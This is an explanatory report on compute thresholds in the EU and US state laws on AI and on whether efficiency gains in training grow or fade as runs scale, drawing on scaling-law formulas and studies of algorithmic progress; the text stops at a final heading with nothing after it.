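# Durable and transient efficiency gains in AI training, and the reliability of compute thresholds

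## Training compute and the thresholds written in law

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, several governments have used this number to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, and laws in California, New York and Illinois set one of 10^26. Developers whose models exceed the threshold have extra duties, such as publishing information about the model and reporting serious incidents.

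Legislators use a compute threshold as a proxy for what a model can do, because more compute generally produces a more capable model when the training method stays the same. But methods change, and some changes, called efficiency gains, reach the same performance with less training compute. A gain is durable if it stays the same size or grows as training runs get larger, and transient if it helps small runs a great deal but large runs hardly at all. The mix of durable and transient gains affects how long a threshold continues to track the risk legislators had in mind when they chose it.

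### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, usually a word or part of a word. The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Large models have many billions of parameters.

During training, the model processes text written by people or other models, and at each position it assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average error of these predictions. The loss at a single position is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, and 2.3 if it gave one tenth. The training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, shifts all the parameters slightly to lower it, and repeats this with more text. Developers call the long first stage of this process pre-training.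 Afterwards they usually fine-tune the model on smaller, selected sets of examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding numbers stored in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation. Each such operation is one FLOP. FLOP counts in this report are totals for a training run, not operations per second.

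A simple rule gives the total. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes the adjustments, takes about four, because the program has to calculate how the loss depends on each parameter and also how it depends on the signals passing between the model's layers. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

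C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation for dense transformers, the standard design in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. One of their examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

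C ≈ 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is less than a hundredth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak the chips reached.

### The loss formula and compute-optimal training

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its data or its training compute. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a widely used one in 2022:

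L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are parameters and tokens as before. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since no predictor can know exactly what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers estimate E and the positive constants A, B, α and β by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of data. The estimates hold for one model design, one kind of data and one training procedure, so changing the method can change any of them.

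The exponents α and β determine how quickly returns diminish. Published fits put α near one third, and at that value each doubling of the parameters removes about a fifth of the remaining size term.

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more data, because 6 × N × D cannot exceed C. Training is compute-optimal when the split gives the lowest loss. Minimising L under that limit gives the condition

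α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

at which a small shift of compute from size to data, or back, no longer helps. Solving for N and D shows that the best model size grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and the best amount of data in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). If the two exponents are equal, both grow with the square root of compute, so a hundred times more compute should go into a model ten times larger trained on ten times more text. A common rule of thumb drawn from the DeepMind work is about 20 tokens per parameter.

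Along this best path, the formula reduces to L = E + K/C^γ, where K is another constant and γ = αβ/(α+β). With α and β both at one third, γ is one sixth, and each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above E. This curve is the technical basis for a compute threshold, because a given amount of compute, allocated optimally, corresponds to a given loss.

Many developers deliberately train on more tokens per parameter than the 20-token rule suggests, usually because smaller models are cheaper to run. Another of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter, using 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the 20-token rule, the same compute would have suited a model of about 33 billion parameters. The operation count alone does not distinguish the two models.

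Loss also differs from capability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, describes loss as falling fairly smoothly with compute, while performance on concrete tasks can jump. During the development of OpenAI's GPT-3, small models scored close to zero on arithmetic, and scores rose well above chance only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but according to the article, all-or-nothing results are often what matters in practice.

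### The laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to tell the government about such training runs and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025, but most American state bills have kept the 10^26 threshold.

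The case for using compute is as much about practicality as accuracy. In *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, Heim (2024) points out that a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, that a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model, and that it rises with cost, which keeps small companies and universities out of scope. Heim treats a threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny, not as the measure of risk. When the paper appeared in April 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10^26.

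The EU's AI Act has two tiers. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act itself sets the threshold for the upper tier. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, in the text consolidated to July 2026, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classifies models that have them as posing systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

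Providers can rebut the presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it, and may argue in the same notice that the model falls short of the frontier. Since developers plan large runs in advance, the notice can be due before training begins. Rebuttal is fairly hard under the guidelines because the provider bears the burden of proof, the obligations continue while the Commission decides, and safeguards it has added to a capable model do not count as a reason for exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

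Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of what might make an amendment necessary. Heim objects to the second example because better chips make an operation cheaper without changing how much it contributes to the model, whereas a better algorithm changes how much capability a given number of operations produces. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update by April 2026.

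California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model whose training used more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A company that trains a model above this threshold is a frontier developer. It must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

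The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and release summaries of their risk assessments. A company with little revenue could therefore train a model with far more than 10^26 operations and owe only the basic duties.

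New York and Illinois have followed California closely. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote the state's RAISE Act around California's definition of a frontier model, with an exception for academic research at accredited universities in the state. It also replaced an earlier compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition and revenue test, and adds a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. As of December 2026, neither law applies yet.

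| Law | Threshold | Applies from | Time to report a serious incident | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | 10^25 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Without undue delay | European Commission, by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | January 2026 | 15 days | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology, first due by January 2027 |
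| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | January 2027 | 72 hours | Legislature, with yearly reports from a state office, starting in 2028 |
| Illinois act | 10^26 | January 2027; many duties from 2028 | 72 hours | Legislature, with yearly reports from the emergency management agency, starting by 2029 |

All three state laws shorten the reporting time to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

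The tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds makes a real difference to how many models they cover. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, using outside estimates from the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, counted three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers now seldom publish their compute totals, so the true numbers may well be higher.

### What goes into the count

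Whether a model reaches a threshold also depends on which operations count towards it, and the EU's rules on this are much more detailed than the American ones. As a general rule, the Commission says providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly updates its parameters, which includes pre-training and fine-tuning. The annex to the guidelines does not list reinforcement learning by name, but the rule covers it because it updates parameters.

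The provider must count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has generated, if the data is not publicly accessible. This includes compute spent on discarded samples, so if the provider generated 100 samples and trained on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. If the provider merged the weights of existing models or started from existing weights, the compute used to train those weights also counts.

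The exclusions matter just as much for efficiency gains. A provider may leave out the compute used to train a larger "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate (distillation). It may also leave out the compute used to train reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. Safety evaluations and exploratory research are also excluded, even when the research leads to a more efficient training method. A developer could therefore use a lot of compute to find a method that lowers the next model's total, and none of that compute would count toward the total.

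An operation counts the same toward a threshold whatever the bit width of its numbers. Computers can store a number in 32 bits, 16, 8 or fewer, and arithmetic on shorter numbers is faster and cheaper. Under the guidelines, providers should count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". The state laws have the same effect, because their definitions cover "integer or floating-point operations" and make no adjustment for bit width.

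The European texts differ slightly on later changes to a model. A recital of the Act (part of its explanatory preamble) refers to activities that enhance a model before deployment, while the guidelines count everything the same provider does to a model, before or after release, as part of one lifecycle. Under the guidelines, providers should track the total compute throughout. A different company that modifies the model generally becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers report their compute estimates to two significant figures, although the Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent.

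In California, New York and Illinois, the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the signed Illinois act also counts material modifications. None of the three definitions mentions synthetic data, merged weights or distillation, so a developer and a state attorney general could disagree about whether the compute used to generate training text counts toward the total. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold, so a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not appear to become a frontier developer.

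### A fixed number and changing methods

Heim argues that, if the architecture and algorithm stay the same, developers cannot easily evade a compute threshold, because cutting compute also cuts capability. Over a few years, however, architectures and algorithms change. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms for language models add the equivalent of a doubling of training compute every nine months. If that rate held equally for runs of every size, three years would bring a sixteenfold gain, and a run of about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the EU's upper threshold, would match what had taken 10^25.

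How a regulator should respond depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models would have to rise as developers use more compute, while one meant to catch any model capable of a particular kind of harm would have to fall as training methods improve. The Commission says that "high-impact capabilities" does not refer to a fixed level and expects the bar to move as models advance. California's act partly reflects both aims. It calls for yearly advice on keeping its definition aimed at frontier models, and the legislature acknowledges in its opening findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

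The sixteenfold figure assumes that an improvement helps as much in a run of 10^26 operations as in the far smaller runs where researchers can afford to test it. That assumption may be wrong for many improvements, so it is unclear whether a fixed operation count keeps its meaning as methods improve.

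## What makes an efficiency gain durable or transient

To tell whether an efficiency gain is durable or transient, researchers have to measure it at several amounts of compute and see how it changes.

### The compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed the compute-equivalent gain as a common unit for improvements that other researchers had measured on different tests. They take an improved model trained with compute C, estimate the compute C' that the unimproved method would need to match its performance, and divide C' by C. A gain of 5 means the improvement raises performance as much as using five times the training compute would. They calculated each gain at the scale the original researchers had used, and left open how it would change with scale.

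*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the efficiency gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach a given performance, the new method needs C/f(C). For example, if f is 2 at 10^20 operations, the new method needs 5 × 10^19 operations to match the old method's performance at 10^20.

The compute-optimal loss curve, L = E + K/C^γ, gives f a formula. Write the reducible loss, the part above the floor E, as a × C^(−b) for the old method and a' × C^(−b') for the new one, and assume that both have the same floor. The constants a and a' set the height of the two curves, and the exponents b and b' set how steeply they fall. The methods perform equally when

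a' × (C/f)^(−b') = a × C^(−b)

Solving for the new method's compute gives C/f = (a'/a)^(1/b') × C^(b/b'). Dividing C by this gives

f(C) = (a/a')^(1/b') × C^(1 − b/b')

The first factor does not depend on compute, so how the gain changes with compute depends only on the exponent 1 − b/b'. If b and b' are equal, the gain is the same at every level of compute. If the new method's curve is steeper (b' larger than b), the gain grows as compute increases. If it is shallower, the gain shrinks and eventually falls below 1, which means the new method needs more compute than the old one. A sensible developer would switch back to the old method at that point, so in practice the gain settles at 1.

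Level and growing gains both count as durable here, but *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) separates them. It calls advances "compute-independent" if they help about equally at every scale and "compute-dependent" if they help mainly at large scale. It has no category for gains that fade.

Small differences in the exponent can substantially change an efficiency gain as compute grows. Suppose a method starts with a gain of 2, and compute then increases ten-thousandfold, as it does between a run of 10^21 operations and the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the new exponent b' is 10% larger than the old exponent b, 1 − b/b' is 0.091, so the gain grows by a factor of 10,000^0.091, or 2.3, and reaches about 4.6. If b' is 5% smaller than b, 1 − b/b' is −0.053 and the gain falls to about 1.2.

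| Increase in compute | Gain with equal exponents | Gain with b' 10% steeper | Gain with b' 5% shallower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 10,000-fold | 2.0 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2.0 | 7.0 | 0.97 |

These figures depend only on the ratio of the two exponents, so they would be the same if b were 0.1. But the size of b matters for measurement. When b is 0.05, a method with a level gain of 2 has a reducible loss only 3.4% below the old method's at equal compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, note that with such a small exponent, a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in the compute estimate. Published exponents vary with the data, how text is split into tokens and how the floor is treated. Gundlach and colleagues got 0.093 for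 a modern transformer and cite 0.154 for the DeepMind fit of 2022.

A compute threshold is set in terms of the new model's compute, whereas f(C) starts from the old model's. Working out how much old-style training a new run is worth therefore requires calculating in the other direction, as Davidson and colleagues do, which changes the exponent to b'/b − 1. The two calculations agree for a level gain. For the 10% steeper exponent, the second gives a gain of 5.0 over the same range instead of 4.6, so a new run of 10^25 operations would be worth 5 × 10^25 operations of the old kind, which is called its effective compute.

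### Time, fine-tuning and cost

Durability describes how well a gain holds up as scale increases, not how long it stays in use. A level gain can become obsolete within a year if someone finds a better method, and a transient gain can stay useful for decades to people who train small models. Scale and time are easy to confuse because training runs have grown every year, by a factor of 4.1 for notable models according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. A gain that grows with compute therefore also grows over time, even if nobody invents anything new. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how observers can mistake the growing advantage of one old invention for a stream of new ones.

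A gain in pre-training may also be lost during fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared two optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters at each training step. AdamW, the standard one, scales each parameter's adjustment separately, while the newer Muon works on whole matrices of parameters. They ran nearly 600 pre-training runs with models of 30 to 600 million parameters, then about 29,000 fine-tuning runs, and measured how well each model learned the new material and how much of its earlier training it forgot.

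Muon consistently gave a lower pre-training loss than AdamW, but once the models had seen enough pre-training data, AdamW gave the better balance of learning and forgetting after fine-tuning. On a set of mathematical questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pre-training tokens per parameter for the smallest model and at only 10 for the largest. Muon's lower pre-training loss is a poor guide to how the finished model performs, which is what a regulator cares about.

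Some improvements make training cheaper without reducing the number of operations, and for these f is 1. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of FlashAttention, which reorganises one of the transformer's calculations to save time and energy but leaves the FLOP count unchanged. Like better chips, such improvements make it cheaper to reach 10^25 operations, so more developers may cross the threshold.

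### Gains that are hard to classify

A fitted curve may not hold beyond the range of runs used to fit it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared two places in a transformer to put normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers passing through the model at a steady size. Putting it before each layer's main calculation (pre-norm) scaled better than putting it after (post-norm) throughout the range tested. Beyond that range, which design is better depends on the floor E. If both designs have the same floor, pre-norm's advantage keeps growing, but if the floors differ, the design with the lower floor eventually wins, whatever the exponents are. At losses below the old method's floor, f is undefined, because the old method can't reach those losses with any amount of compute. It is therefore more accurate to include the range when labelling a gain, as in "growing between 10^18 and 10^20 operations".

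Other gains depend on retuning. The best learning rate, which scales each parameter update, often changes with model size. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives to AdamW and found that the gain from the best ones, including Muon, fell from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. The paper's fit predicts that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion, so on this evidence the gain is transient.

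Qiu and colleagues used the same model shapes but found a steady gain of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They rescaled the learning rate and one other setting by a rule as the models grew. When they left both settings fixed, the gain quickly vanished. Wen and colleagues also adjusted their settings with size, but they predicted the settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models from smaller ones and describe a full check of the prediction only for AdamW. If the prediction was worse for Muon, that could account for some of the decline they found. The two groups also used different batch sizes and amounts of data, so tuning may not explain the whole disagreement.

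The simplest way to handle such cases is to treat the tuning rule as part of the method. A gain then counts as durable even if it stays level only when the developer searches for new settings at each size. The search uses compute, but the EU's count excludes it as exploratory research.

When text is scarce, f depends on the supply of data as well as on compute. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 million distinct tokens, repeated ten times. They compared making the model larger with looping, which passes the text through the same layers several times. Looping needed 2.2 times less compute to match the best result from larger models, and the best number of loops rose from about one to about seven as compute increased. With fresh text, the best number stayed between one and two at every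 compute budget. The gain from extra loops therefore grows with compute only if the supply of text doesn't keep up.

The best number of passes over the training text can also change with model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a 35-million-parameter model had a lower loss after 36 passes over Wikipedia-derived text than after 24, but 24 passes were better at 80 million parameters. To classify such a gain as durable or transient, researchers have to say how much text they expect to have at each amount of compute.

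The size of an efficiency gain also depends on how performance is measured. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning a model on human instructions and preferences improved results on instruction-following tests as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute, but gave no improvement on many standard language tests. A lower loss also doesn't always bring higher task scores. Wen and colleagues found that, for models with 1.2 billion parameters and a large data budget, Muon still had a lower loss than AdamW but a slightly lower average benchmark score (66.98 against 67.15).

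Some tests are too hard to show which design learns a skill more efficiently at this scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, still scored close to chance on two-step reasoning done without writing out the steps. By contrast, loss and task accuracy were closely linked in *Small-Scale Experiments*, where pre-norm and post-norm models with equal loss had equal accuracy on the tasks tested. That link may not hold for other changes, so evidence of a durable gain in loss is only indirect evidence of a gain on tasks.

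A gain can also grow against one reference method and stay level against another. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Based on earlier studies, they assume that these models need half the compute of a dense transformer at every scale, so their gain over dense transformers stays at 2. The same models' gain over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, grows by about 63% a year. This growth comes from the transformer's steeper loss curve, with a fitted exponent of 0.093 against 0.067 for the LSTM, combined with the yearly increase in compute.

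The definition of f explains the result. If B replaces A and D later replaces B, then

f(A to D, at C) = f(A to B, at C) × f(B to D, at C/f(A to B, at C))

The gain from B to D applies at the smaller amount of compute that B needs. If the gain from A to B grows with compute and the gain from B to D stays constant, the total gain from A to D still grows, but all of the growth comes from the step from A to B. For a compute threshold, a natural reference is the method in common use when legislators chose the threshold, because their idea of what 10^25 operations could produce came from models trained that way.

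The performance target can similarly distort a comparison. According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), an easy target makes better algorithms look unimportant, since early models soon reach it with more compute. With a hard target, better algorithms appear to explain almost all the progress.

### An experiment that can classify a gain

Chen and colleagues ran a good example of such an experiment using fresh text. They tested several changes to the transformer, tuning each design separately and giving each its own ratio of tokens to parameters. They then trained models of each design at a series of compute budgets, from about 10^18 to 10^20 operations, and interpolated between measured points to work out how much compute the standard transformer would have needed to match each loss.

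Making the transformer deeper gave a steady gain of about 1.08 over the range. Adding a step that normalises the signal and mixes in the output of the early layers gave a gain that rose from 1.12 to 1.25. Combining this step with extra layers, some of them added partway through training, gave a gain that rose from 1.30 to 1.55. The design with only the extra step lost its improvement in the exponent when it used the standard transformer's settings instead of settings tuned for it.

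They checked the fit by training a 7.4-billion-parameter model of the combined design with eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Its loss was slightly lower than predicted. They estimate a gain of 1.8 at that scale and project 2.7 at 10^25 operations. But the check covered only the new design, so the 1.8 still relies on an extrapolated curve for the standard transformer. The projection to 10^25 extrapolates across almost four more orders of magnitude.

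A fair comparison requires tuning the baseline as carefully as the new method. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. A researcher who tuned a new method but left that recipe unchanged could therefore report a twofold gain even if the method gave none. Wen and colleagues also recommend comparing only finished runs, because the loss curves of two optimizers can cross as the learning rate falls towards the end of training. The compute total should include any extra operations that the new method needs.

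Researchers also have to decide how much a gain can vary with compute and still count as level. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.089 for one without four of the improvements made since 2017. They treat those improvements as level, although the exponents differ by 4 to 5%. Chen and colleagues' projection implies a difference of about the same percentage, which they call an improvement in the exponent. If Gundlach and colleagues' fits held from 10^16 to 10^25 operations, the gain would be about 2.4 times as large at the top of that range as at the bottom. Reporting f at each end of a stated range is more informative than the label alone.

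Forethought notes that a single test would be enough to measure a gain already known to be the same at every scale. Finding out whether a gain changes with scale takes more than two small runs of each method. Sanderson and colleagues tested their classification on nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, at two sizes. A straight line fits any two points exactly, so two sizes can't show how large the errors are or whether the true curve bends.

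The errors can easily be large enough to matter. With a scaling exponent b of 0.05, a 1% error in loss changes the estimated gain by about a fifth, and in one of Wen and colleagues' examples, adjusting two of AdamW's settings lowered the loss by 1%. Suppose the true gain is 2 at every size, and researchers measure it at two sizes a factor of ten apart, with 1% errors in opposite directions. They could find a gain of 1.6 at the smaller size and 2.4 at the larger. Extending that trend over four more tenfold increases would predict a gain of 12. With the errors reversed, the same calculation would predict that the new method needs three times as much compute as the old one. A true 10% increase in the exponent raises the gain by only 23% for each tenfold increase in compute, which is about as much as a 1% error in loss changes a single measurement.

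Some gains shrink and then grow as compute increases, so they do not follow a simple power of compute. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most additional compute into larger models, whereas the DeepMind work of 2022 favoured increasing model size and data equally. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching to the DeepMind approach, which gives about 2.6 at 10^16 operations, 1.0 at 10^19 and 7 at 10^23. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) also estimates that the gain is greater at larger scales, rising from 1.75 for models the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 to 4 for models the size of Google's PaLM. Tests at only 10^16 and 10^18 operations would have made the gain look transient, although it grows throughout the range where compute thresholds apply.

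## How much past progress depended on scale

Experiments on single changes don't show how much of the past decade's progress depended on scale. To estimate that, some researchers fit a trend to the published results of hundreds of models. Others rebuild old methods and train them alongside new ones.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI. For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, they collected results for more than 400 models on three standard sets of text. About 230 of the models came with everything they needed: the loss, the publication date, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. They then took DeepMind's loss formula and replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with the calendar year:

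N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y0))

Y is the year of publication, Y0 is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates of progress. Compute is proportional to N × D, so adding a and b gives the growth rate of effective compute.

They compared about 90 versions of this formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year (1.8 to 6.3). Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Over the same period, the compute that developers used grew about a millionfold.

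No two models in the data differ in efficiency by even a factor of 10,000, so the 22,000-fold total is an extrapolation. It assumes that progress helped runs of every size equally, which Ho and colleagues warned might be wrong. They also tried versions in which the scaling exponents changed over time, and these predicted the left-out results almost as well. Newer models also tended to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effects of time and scale.

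Developers also choose how much compute to use, and the choice may depend on how good their methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this can bias the estimated trend. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, some of the improvement from methods is attributed to data, and the fit understates progress. If good methods let a company use less data, the fit overstates progress. In simulations based on the real dates and dataset sizes, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when the correlation between data and methods was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5.

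Whitfill leaves the direction of the bias open but notes that controlled experiments put the data exponent β at about 0.37, whereas the fit by Ho and colleagues gives about 0.04. As a first guess, that would mean Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Correcting an error of that size for both parameters and data would cut the total gain from 22,000-fold to about threefold. Direct experiments have found larger gains than that even in tiny models, so selection bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the exponents. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the sizes of the models in their data.

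### Rebuilding the old methods

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000 figure with ablation experiments. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer's main calculation | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
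| AdamW optimizer | SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding, which marks the order of tokens by rotating vectors | Sinusoidal encoding, which adds fixed waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a non-linear step inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simplified normalisation | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine schedule for lowering the learning rate | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |

Multiplying the individual gains along the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer predicts a 21.7-fold total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs and compared them directly, they measured a 7.9-fold gain. They draw an analogy with a Model T engine, which would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. Removing one component from a modern design can therefore exaggerate how much that component contributed.

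The size of this shortfall depends on how one measures the combined gain. For four of the changes made since 2017, multiplying the separate gains predicts a combined gain of 3.55. The fitted scaling curves give only 1.33, while individual training curves give 2.7. For the full path from the LSTM, using individual training curves instead of fitted scaling curves lowers the measured gain from 7.9 to 5.9.

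Some improvements were too hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough values from other studies: 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including these brings the total to about 76, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

### Two changes that grow with compute

To look for the missing gains at larger scales, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on C4, a public collection of web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design. With the floor E set at 1.9, the fitted curves for the reducible loss were

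transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The gap grows because the transformer's curve is steeper. Extending the curves to the compute of notable models in 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times.

The other change that depends on scale is the switch from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute, which favours larger models, to DeepMind's equal split. Under Kaplan's rule, model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times as much compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's rule to the small size of the experiments, the parameters Kaplan left out of the count, and a fixed-length warm-up at the start of every run.

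The two rules differ more as compute increases. At 10^23 operations, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens, while the DeepMind formula that Gundlach and colleagues use gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. The gain from switching to the DeepMind formula reaches 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their compute figure for a notable 2023 model, and would be about 46 at the EU's threshold of 10^25. These gains apply only if developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, which Gundlach and colleagues say is unclear for many models.

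Their estimate for 2023 has three parts:

| Source of gain | Size at 1.3 × 10^22 operations | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to DeepMind's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes treated as level, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The 88% from the first two rows is a share on a logarithmic scale, because shares of a product add up only on that scale. These figures come from the revised version of the paper. The first version, from November 2025, included the extrapolation to 2025, as *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* describes.

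Gundlach and colleagues put the remaining gap at 6.5, the ratio of 22,000 to 3,360. But the 22,000 covers 2014 to 2023, while their total of 3,360 covers 2012 to 2023. At one halving every eight months, the longer period would give about 93,000, and the gap would be nearer 28.

For small runs of 10^16 operations, all the progress of the decade amounts to an estimated gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give for hardware over ten years. A university group training small models has therefore gained far less from better methods than a frontier company has.

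The two large durable gains, transformers (2017) and DeepMind's rule (2022), were both available before legislators set any compute threshold. If a regulator takes the methods of 2023 as the reference, those methods already include both gains. A threshold's reliability depends on whether later changes behave in the same way, and the historical total doesn't show that.

### How far to trust the reconstruction

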